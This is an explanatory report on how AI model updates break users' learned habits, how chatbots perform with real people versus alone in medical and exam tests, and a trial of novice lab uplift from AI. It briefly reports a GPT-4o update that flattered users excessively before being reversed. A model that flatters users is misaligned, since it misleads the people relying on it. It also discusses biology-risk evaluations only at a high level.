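training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

The new model is trained to minimize this loss. When λ is zero, the old model has no influence. As λ rises, the loss penalizes errors on cases the old model got right more heavily than errors on cases it got wrong, so the new model keeps more of the old one's correct answers but may be less accurate overall. The researchers found that they could make updates more compatible while keeping accuracy high, so some compatibility may be possible with little or no drop in accuracy.

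Even a noticeable loss of accuracy can be worth accepting. Suppose the penalty limits the new model in the example to 82 correct answers but preserves all 80 that the old model got right. The team scores 98 from the first day and 98.2 once the user has learned about the two improvements. With the more accurate but incompatible model, the team does ten points worse for a period before eventually doing 0.3 points better.

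The penalty weights all the old model's correct answers equally, although an error matters more where a user has stopped checking. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to each user, and the benefits varied widely. More recent work, such as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), still concentrates on classification, where each case has one right label. A chatbot's developer would first have to decide what counts as still getting a case right, since two good answers can differ in every sentence.

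### Prompts written for another version

Researchers can easily separate the effect of upgrading an image generator from the effect of users rewording their prompts by running old prompts on the new version and new prompts on the old one. Lin (2025), in *Learning to Prompt*, did this for the popular image generator Midjourney when it was upgraded from version 3 to version 4 in November 2022.

Lin took the final prompts from 1,000 sessions with each version and paired each old prompt with a similar new one. Lin ran every prompt on both versions, had a language model describe the images, and turned the descriptions into numerical vectors. Lin then measured how far changing the prompts, the model, or both moved the vectors towards the new version's typical output. Changing only the prompts accounted for 73% of the total shift and changing only the model for 20%. The other 7% appeared only when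 both changed.

The 73% probably overstates how much users adapted. The paired prompts came from different sessions, so one might describe a robot in a city and the other a robot in a forest. Lin's method would count that difference as a prompt change even if nobody had reacted to the upgrade. The figures also measure what the images contained, not whether they were better.

Better evidence of adaptation comes from following the same 500 regular users through the 50 prompts before the release and the 50 after it. Their prompts grew by 3.3 words from an average of 19.6, and the number of meaningful words rose sharply right after the release. They used more words for colours and photography, which the new version understood better, and fewer words like "realistic", because it produced realistic images anyway.

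Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, found a more even split in an experiment that avoids the problem of differing subjects. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to one of OpenAI's image generators (DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote prompts automatically) and asked them to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced about half of the improvement. The other half came from the longer, more detailed prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 3. Those prompts brought no significant benefit on DALL-E 2.

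Each person in that experiment used only one model, so nobody experienced an update. But the results suggest that outdated prompting habits do limited damage, because the old prompts still worked better on the new model than on the old one. Outdated checking habits are more dangerous. A user can see at once that an image is wrong and reword the prompt, but may never notice a mistake in an answer about sales tax that they didn't check.

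Automatic prompt rewriting, meant to save users effort, removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. It often added unwanted details or changed the prompt's meaning, and participants did not know it was happening. An update that changes such hidden steps could make users misjudge what the model itself can do.

### Correct answers that language models lose

Language models also lose correct answers when developers update them. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) gave the same questions to old and new versions of small open-weight models. They studied five updates in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, released between December 2023 and April 2025. For each update, they measured the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, which is one minus the compatibility score.

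| Test | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25% to 29% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3% to 24% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10% to 25% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10% to 14% |

An update can change far more answers than the change in average accuracy suggests. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose by 2.1 points, or about 63 questions. But Qwen3 got 365 questions wrong that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, and about 430 right that Qwen2.5 had missed.

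These losses probably overstate the damage to users' habits. On the multiple-choice tests, they were concentrated among answers the old model had little confidence in, and some of those were presumably lucky guesses that no user would have learned to rely on. This explanation works less well for programming, where the old model's confidence was a poorer guide to which answers would be lost. But the programming results are less precise, because each update lost only 10 to 40 answers.

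The models were also far weaker than today's best, and Sheng and Lu did not let them reason at length before answering. A stronger model may lose a smaller share of its correct answers when it is updated. Qwen2.5 solved over 90% of the GSM8K problems, and its successor got only 2.6% of those wrong. But a user who has seen a model get a type of problem right nearly every time has little reason to keep checking it, and so may miss new errors even if there are only a few.

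It would help if the developer could warn users which answers had become unreliable. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence was a good guide to these answers only when it was known which questions the old model had answered correctly. Among those questions, confidence ranked one the new model got wrong as riskier than one it still got right 82% to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Without that information, which a deployed system lacks, the figure dropped to between 59% and 63%. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly improved accuracy in only one of three trials, because it also replaced correct new answers with wrong old ones.

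### How users reacted when GPT-4o changed

Users noticed several changes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. In April 2025, an update made it flatter people excessively. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users said this made it unusable, and that OpenAI reversed the update after a week. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users complained that the new model could not follow the private language they had developed with the old one.

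*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) measured reactions to model updates in 668,000 Reddit posts. Around the release of GPT-5, the share of positive posts about OpenAI's models fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 points. People complained about a forced upgrade and broken routines for writing and coding, and some mourned the loss of a companion. Complaints eased after GPT-5.1, although the paper describes this as less anger rather than new enthusiasm. But when Anthropic released Claude 4 and made its coding agent widely available at the same time, the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 points.

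The calmer posts after GPT-5.1 don't show that people had rebuilt their habits. OpenAI had restored access to GPT-4o after the protests, so some users no longer needed to adapt. Others may have left or stopped posting. Users' mood is also a poor measure of safety, because people can be content with a model when they haven't noticed its new errors.

Some changes affected safeguards rather than the model's abilities. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. Users could then no longer rely on what they had learned about GPT-4o to predict the replies they would get on those topics.

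*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, which people used to campaign for GPT-4o. Of 57,419 posts with enough content to classify, 7.9% were mainly about interventions such as model switching, safety mechanisms and other configuration changes. Another 6.7% were about how OpenAI handled the removal and replacement of the model. The campaigners were a self-selected group, and their posts don't show whether they reworded their requests, accepted the new limits or moved to another service.

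Users may not know that refusals have changed, since Dai and colleagues detected changes that companies had not announced. Someone who has learned that a chatbot always refuses to discuss a subject may never ask about it again, and so miss that the developer has relaxed the rule. People who treat refusals as warnings could make a more dangerous mistake. If a chatbot used to decline questions about risky combinations of medicines and now answers them, a user could take the answer as a sign that the combination is safe.

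### How quickly people relearn

The image studies suggest that people can adjust their prompts within a session, but learning when to trust a model seems slower and less even. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tracked how people interpreted an AI's stated confidence over 50 trials. At first, when the AI reported 50% confidence, they assumed it was right about 65% of the time. Their judgement improved on average, but one group did not learn. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which analyses 7,200 judgements by 240 people, likewise distinguishes learning from inertia, in which a person leaves a belief unchanged.

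None of this measures how users recover from an update to a language model, and there are reasons to expect old beliefs to persist. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the beliefs people formed about an AI's accuracy during an earlier task strongly predicted whether they delegated the next task to it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises research showing that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. Individual Copilot users' requests also hardly changed over months, though how they checked its output may have changed.

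People in experiments usually find out whether the AI was right, but users at work find out only if they check or something goes wrong. In the example with 100 cases, the new model is wrong on one in eight of the cases that the user has stopped checking. If the user spot-checks one in ten of those, they find the first new error after 80 such cases on average, when about nine others have already got through. Rarer errors take longer to find, so an error rate of one in 100 would raise the average to 1,000 cases.

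### What users would need to know about an update

Announcing that the new model is more accurate, as is usual, could make things worse. If the user in the example responds by accepting every answer, the team scores 85, three points less than if the user had ignored the announcement. If the user knew where the ten new errors were, the team would score 97. Telling people only that the model has been updated may not make them more careful either. According to research summarised in *Assessing Policy Updates*, such a notice can help restore trust after failures, whether or not that trust is warranted.

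A developer would therefore have to report what got worse in terms users can recognise from their own work. The accountant could act on a warning that the new model is "less reliable on sales tax across borders", but not on a one-point fall on a finance benchmark. The compatibility score for each kind of task would show how much of what users had learned still applied, and a few examples of new errors would show them what to look for.

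Developers could calculate this from a static evaluation. They already run many of the same tests on successive versions, so they would only need to compare the answers case by case instead of by average. That comparison would have revealed the problem in the example before release, though not how long users would take to adapt. To measure adaptation time, a developer could take people experienced with the old model, move a randomly chosen half to the new one, and compare the two groups' finished work over several weeks.

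Sometimes the new errors will follow no pattern that anyone can describe. The developer could then report the share of answers that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and advise users to check more answers of every kind for a while, which would take them extra time.

A notice about changes to safeguards would have to list the subjects on which the model now refuses more or less, and the product would have to show when a different model is answering. Precise details could help people get around the safeguards, but broad categories would reveal little that those people couldn't learn with a few attempts.

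Users also need time and a way to compare the versions themselves. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping established models available during a transition where possible. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Wu notes that the company has not offered software developers a fixed copy of the model's later version, and that the latest fixed copy dates from November 2024. Outsiders therefore can't rerun old requests on the version many people had got used to, or calculate how compatible its replacement was.

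Keeping an old model available also preserves its faults. OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and campaigners who wanted GPT-4o back most often cited trust or relational continuity as their reason.

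## Test scores of chatbots alone and of people using them

A model's test score can mislead after an update because users still act on what they learned from the old version. It can also mislead when users have learned nothing yet, because a test of the model alone leaves out what the user has to do. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a pain in their side has to decide which symptoms to mention, make sense of the reply and choose what to do.

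### Medical advice for 1,298 members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The Oxford-led team gave UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as though the participant were the patient. The conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they thought relevant.

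Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the relevant conditions. A participant's list counted as correct if at least one condition on it matched one on the four doctors' list.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

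When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts its score a little under half. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right course of action. Across all four groups, people chose correctly in 43% of cases and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

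Chatbots alone outscored people using them by about 60 percentage points on identifying conditions but only about 13 on choosing a course of action. Part of the larger gap may come from the scoring, because participants listed 1.33 conditions on average and a chatbot that listed more would have had more chances of a match. Scoring the course of action doesn't have this problem. The course of action also matters more for safety, because a patient who goes to hospital for the wrong reason still gets seen. Even when given all the facts, the models chose the wrong course of action in nearly half of cases, so a static evaluation would have revealed these errors to a developer before anyone recruited participants.

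### Where the information got lost

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their scores when given the full text, probably because many participants had not told them enough. Even when a relevant condition came up, participants left it out of their answers about half the time.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could usefully reply. The chatbots also responded inconsistently. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

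Participants then had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions, which averaged 2.21 conditions per conversation. Only 34% of the suggestions were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final lists, so participants did hardly better than if they had picked at random. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, as saying that AI has the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it".

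In the formula for harm, users who leave out symptoms change D, the mix of requests the model receives, and users who trust the wrong suggestion lower c, the catch rate. A test that gives the model a complete description doesn't measure either effect.

The participants were not ill, which could have raised or lowered their scores. A person in real pain has more reason to concentrate and can answer follow-up questions that the scenario's text doesn't cover, but may be too frightened to describe the problem clearly.

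### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. One used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models almost always scored higher on the exam questions than people did with the models' help. Their exam scores also did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

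The other test replaced the human participants with simulated patients. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play someone with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models ten times. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both more often than real people did.

The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the course of action, real people scored only about 2 or 3 points higher, and that relationship was uncertain. The simulated scores for naming conditions had no relationship to the real ones.

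### Exam questions turned into conversations

The medical trial covered only ten scenarios. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with help from either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked. They earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

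The researchers prevented participants from copying and pasting the questions, because people who bring their own problem to a chatbot usually have no written question to paste. This restriction is realistic for a patient but less so for a student with a worksheet on the screen.

The researchers scored the models alone by giving them each question 50 times, with its answer options, and letting them reply freely. The table compares these scores with those of people who went straight to the chatbot. The last column gives a range because the two groups of participants differed slightly.

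| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% | 78–81% |
| High school mathematics | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% | 41–45% |
| College mathematics | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% | 28–40% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% | 46–55% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% | 73–79% |

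People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone in every subject except moral reasoning. People using Llama did about as well as Llama alone in mathematics and much better in moral reasoning, where they already knew most of the answers. They may have done even better in moral reasoning without Llama (79%, compared with 72% using it), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Users' accuracy was harder to predict on individual questions than on average. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If the users' answers had followed the same pattern as the model's, the correlation would have been around 0.9, even with so few users per question.

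Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning that the user typed something close to the original question and submitted the model's answer. Chang and colleagues also examined more than 300 conversations in which the user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had got right in all 50 solo attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In most of them, the user had asked something different from the original question, often leaving out a necessary fact.

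Conversation sometimes helped too. Users correctly answered some questions that their model almost always got wrong when tested alone, and in nearly half of those conversations the model had supplied the right answer. Users also corrected some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's.

The chatbots made people more accurate overall in ChatBench but not in the medical trial. When people in ChatBench answered a question alone before consulting the chatbot, they then corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The most likely reason for the different results is that the studies compared chatbots with different alternatives. ChatBench forbade outside help, so people without the chatbot had to rely on what they already knew. In the medical trial, the alternative was a search engine, which is what most people would actually use.

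### How the answer format changes the comparison

Many leaderboards require a model to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, which prevents it from working through the problem first. On high school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% under this rule and 85% when it could reply freely. People using it scored 70%, so neither score was a good estimate of their accuracy. Averaged over subjects and models, single-letter scores differed from users' accuracy by 21 percentage points, and free-reply scores differed by 10.

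This choice also affects claims that people and AI do better together than either does alone. People with GPT-4o had an average score of about 78%, weighted by the number of questions in each subject. That is higher than the 71% GPT-4o scored alone when it had to answer with a single letter, but lower than the 87% it scored when it could reply freely.

### Skill alone and skill with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the ChatBench data to find out whether some people are especially good at working with a chatbot. A raw score can't show this, because one person may have had easier questions or may simply know more mathematics. They therefore estimated two abilities for each person, using a statistical method that also accounts for the difficulty of each question:

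chance of a right answer alone = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

chance of a right answer with AI = 1 / (1 + e^−(κ − β − γ))

Here θ is the person's ability alone and κ is their ability with the AI. β is the question's difficulty for people working alone, and γ is how much the AI's help changes that difficulty. If β and γ are both 0, a person with θ = 0 and κ = 1 has a 50% chance of getting the question right alone and a 73% chance with the AI.

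Most people gave only three solo answers, so the estimate of any one person's θ is very rough. But the data from all 667 people are enough to estimate how the two abilities vary and how closely they are related. A model with two abilities predicted held-out answers better than a model with one. The correlation between θ and κ was 0.34 in the full data and 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone. The higher figure is probably more accurate because it uses twice as many solo answers per person. Either way, the people who did best alone were not always those who did best with a chatbot.

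People with a higher κ tended to write messages that took account of what the chatbot did and didn't know, for example by explaining their own level of knowledge or asking whether it could be wrong. A language model rated the messages for this, and its ratings predicted how well people did with the chatbot but did not clearly predict how well they did alone. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that this does not establish a cause, since a well-written message may get a better answer whatever the user was thinking.

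The result of a test with people therefore depends on who takes part. If one model's testers happened to have a higher κ than another's, the first model would look better than it was. Randomly assigning people to models evens out this difference in a large sample, but a developer that recruits only experienced chatbot users may still overestimate how well beginners will do.

Riedl and Weidmann also conclude that people and chatbots together achieved gains that neither could have achieved alone, which they call synergy. Part of their evidence is that people improved even on questions the AI "could not solve alone". But they identified those questions from GPT-4o's single-letter scores, and it could solve many more when it was free to explain its reasoning. A more convincing analysis in the same paper used the free replies. On questions that both the person and the model would probably have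 got wrong alone, the pair did 4.6 percentage points better than if they had always followed whichever of the two was more likely to be right. The plausible range was about 1 to 8 points, so the synergy looks real but modest.

### Advice that users can't question

Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to a 2021 experiment, led by Bansal, in which people could not talk to the AI. The 1,621 participants judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive, or answered questions from an American law school admission test. Some worked alone, and others first saw an AI's answer, its stated confidence and, in most groups, an explanation.

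| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Change where the AI was right | Change where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| Law school test | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

People using the AI scored higher than both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks. But they did worse than people working alone on each of the 23 items the AI got wrong. They gained overall because they followed the AI on the many items it got right.

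The benefit therefore depends on how often the AI is right. On book reviews, if the gain of 6.3 points and the loss of 10.9 points stayed the same, the advice would do more harm than good once the AI's accuracy fell below 63%. On the law school test, the break-even point would be about 37%. People would probably follow an AI less if it were wrong more often, but an experiment with fixed accuracy can't show how long that change would take.

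Participants also varied widely in how readily they followed the AI. On beer reviews and the law school test, this tendency varied almost as much as their judgement did. Someone who nearly always follows the AI will look skilled when it is accurate and careless when it isn't, without behaving any differently.

Riedl and Weidmann take the contrast with ChatBench as a sign that dialogue lets people benefit from an AI that is wrong. That may be true, since a user who doubts an answer can ask again. But the 2021 experiment also used different tasks and a simpler kind of AI. Its AI gave fixed answers, whereas a chatbot that fails a test question may answer it correctly when a user rewords it. An experiment could isolate the effect of dialogue by giving people the same questions and randomly assigning them either a chatbot or a fixed copy of its first answer.

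### Whether simulated users can replace people

Better simulated users could make interactive tests much cheaper. Chang and colleagues trained one by fine-tuning GPT-4o on their participants' conversations. It writes a user's first message and then, after each reply, either writes the next message or chooses an answer. They trained it on 237 questions and tested it on the other 159.

| Method of predicting users' accuracy on each question | Correlation, GPT-4o users | Average error | Correlation, Llama users | Average error |
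|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free replies | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulated users, untrained | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulated users, trained | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

The untrained simulator predicted people's results no better overall than the model's own score did, mainly because it rarely made the mistakes people make. Training made it more realistic, but its predictions for Llama users still correlated only slightly better with the real results than a static evaluation did. It had also learned from conversations with the same two models it was tested on, so the test doesn't show how well it would predict people's results with a new model.

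Other studies have found similar weaknesses in simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who asked AI agents to carry out tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and never realistically frustrated or vague, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for *Lost in Simulation* and found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were an especially poor substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so relying on simulations could hide problems that affect these groups most.

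*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports more encouraging results, using simulators given profiles of real users that included their background and writing style. The simulators' ratings of AI assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings, in both mathematics tutoring and document writing. That may be good enough to compare early versions of a product. But the correlation measures agreement about which assistants are better, and a simulator could rank the assistants correctly while badly underestimating how often people end up with a wrong answer.

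### What static evaluations do well

Testing a model with people takes much longer than testing it alone. A developer can run a static evaluation on a new model overnight, but the medical trial took nearly eight weeks to collect responses. Its results appeared in a journal in February 2026, the month OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Participant fees were not the main obstacle, at £2.25 each or about £2,900 in total.

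Small differences between models are also hard to detect in tests with people. A researcher needs about 1,100 independent answers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between user scores of 75% and 80%. In a ChatBench pilot with 100 participants, Chang and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and dropped GPT-4o mini from the main study. In a static evaluation, researchers can repeat each question 50 times at little cost, and others can run the same test.

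Static evaluations can also rank models correctly, which is enough for a company that only wants to choose the better one. In ChatBench, GPT-4o scored higher than Llama in every subject, both alone and with people who used the chatbot without attempting the question first. When people did attempt the question first, the two models tied on elementary mathematics and GPT-4o scored higher in the other subjects.

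But testing the models alone overstated how much the choice between them mattered to users' accuracy. GPT-4o's average lead over Llama was 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, 9 when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they tried the question themselves first. A company might reasonably prefer a cheap model that runs on a phone if it lowered users' accuracy by 5 points, but not if it lowered it by 25.

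ChatBench is also an easy test of whether models keep their ranking when people use them, because it compares only two models of very different strength. The three models in the medical trial were closer in strength, and their order was less stable. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions when tested alone, but GPT-4o's users named relevant conditions slightly more often than Llama 3's users, a difference that could be due to chance. Command R+ had the lowest score alone, yet it mentioned a relevant condition in more of its conversations with users than the other two models.

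### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

All the models in the medical trial and ChatBench date from 2024. In the medical trial, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of scenarios when they had the full text, so a newer model could raise that score by at most about 5 points. To help people much more, it would have to get them to mention the symptoms they leave out and make its main conclusion hard to overlook. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better benchmark scores would lead to better results for users.

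Newer models may have become less sensitive to how patients express themselves. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, in 115,200 calls and found that patients' style of speech did not change the diagnosis. That would remove one cause of failure in the medical trial, where similar messages drew opposite advice. But every call included the patient's main complaint and the history of the illness, so the study did not test what happens when someone forgets to mention a symptom.

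Chatbots may still be weak at judging how urgently someone needs care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of such advice, cites an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions. In that test, ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. However, these error rates may reflect the test as much as the product. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that the way researchers pose the cases affects how often models seem to fail.

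*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests of LLMs start after someone has already turned a patient's vague worry into a clear case. It proposes a separate test of the earlier stage, which would check whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, judges urgency when facts are missing, and writes a usable summary for a clinician. Developers could run much of this test without participants, and it covers the stage where the medical trial's chatbots first lost information. It would not show whether patients understand or follow the advice.

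### Proposals for tests with people

Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test medical chatbots with a varied group of real users before public release. They suggest starting with invented scenarios, which put nobody at risk, and moving to more realistic conditions only once users succeed in the invented ones.

Kulveit and colleagues propose testing with simulated users after standalone tests and before tests with people. Developers could use the simulations to try out designs quickly, but not to make the final decision, because current simulators poorly represent tiredness, emotion and the variety of real users. Shared testing platforms could lower the cost of tests with people, much as specialist companies already recruit patients for clinical trials.

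They also sketch a first benchmark for programming, which would compare four ways of fixing real problems reported in open-source projects: a person alone, an AI alone, a person working alongside an AI, and a person and an AI taking turns. Researchers would measure how many problems each arrangement solved, how good the code was and how long the work took. They would also record how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI's suggestions, which comes close to measuring the catch rate directly. The developers would solve other problems without help before and after the session, to show whether using the AI had changed their skills.

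One session still leaves little time for adaptation. Participants in the medical trial saw at most two scenarios, and those in ChatBench answered nine questions with the chatbot in a study that took about 25 minutes. The 2021 experiment with fixed advice had 20 or 50 items per person, which gave people more chance to form an impression of the AI, but Riedl and Weidmann's analysis does not track how their reliance changed from item to item. Because all three studies tested people with an unfamiliar assistant, they can't show whether those people would later learn to describe their symptoms more fully or stop checking the answers.

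*Tailored to you* (2026) brought people back for several sessions. Whichever version of the chatbot they used, participants rated it as more competent and useful over time, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. More disclosure could help a medical chatbot, which needs to know about symptoms and medicines. But people could also question a chatbot less as they come to see it as more competent, and these ratings don't show whether the answers they accepted were right.

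*Long-term Measurements* (2026) compares existing ways of studying how people use AI over time. Randomized trials let researchers control which model each person uses, and the paper cites one study that lasted three weeks and another that lasted four. But participants have to return at set times, and some drop out. If a tenth of the remaining participants dropped out after each session, 66% would reach the fifth, and those who stayed might be those who liked the chatbot. People who know researchers are reading their conversations may also behave differently from those who use a chatbot for their own purposes.

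*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking users about a chatbot's answer again after they have acted on it, because their opinion may change once they see the result. For example, a patient whose chatbot missed a serious condition may not find out about the mistake until weeks later.

A repeated version of ChatBench could combine these ideas. Each week, researchers would give the same people new questions of known difficulty, including some the chatbot was known to get wrong, and tell a randomly chosen half of the people which of their answers had been right. Estimating κ for each week would show whether people were getting better at working with the chatbot. Their accuracy on the questions it got wrong would show whether they were also becoming more likely to accept its mistakes.

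## Novices with AI help in a biology laboratory

People in the medical trial got less help from chatbots than the models' test scores suggested, which was bad for them. When the knowledge is dangerous, the same shortfall keeps other people safer, and a model becomes less safe as its users learn to get more out of it.

Developers use biology tests to decide how tightly to restrict a model. Anthropic, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

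If the tests overstate the danger, scientists lose help with legitimate work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. If the tests understate the danger, a company may give everyone a model that helps a few people cause enormous harm.

### What the question-and-answer tests measure

Some tests of hazardous biology knowledge resemble textbook exams, while others cover research skills such as interpreting figures. The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about how to solve practical problems in virology experiments. The research group Epoch AI considers it much more informative about real risk than two other common tests because it targets tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually acquire through practice.

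In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on such questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Until then, developers could cite models' below-expert scores as evidence that the risk was low. They could no longer do so once models outscored the experts, but the high scores didn't show that models were dangerous, because experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong.

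### Eight weeks in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use AI models' knowledge to do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

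The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well a released product's safeguards work. All participants took a four-hour course on using AI models before the researchers assigned the groups.

Participants received goals but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The tasks used low-risk materials but required skills that also matter for making a dangerous virus. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

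Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports each task's success rate in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |

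None of these differences was significant either, though the one for growing cells came close. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap widened to 80% versus 63% and became significant. That result deserves less weight because it excludes people who dropped out and the researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes.

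Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. But it suggests that the models helped people start the tasks and get further in them, even if people rarely finished.

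### Why "no significant effect" doesn't mean "no effect"

A non-significant result means chance could easily have produced the observed difference. The true effect could still be large if the trial was too small to detect it. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI ran from a drop of about 10 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 7. A doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, falls just inside that range.

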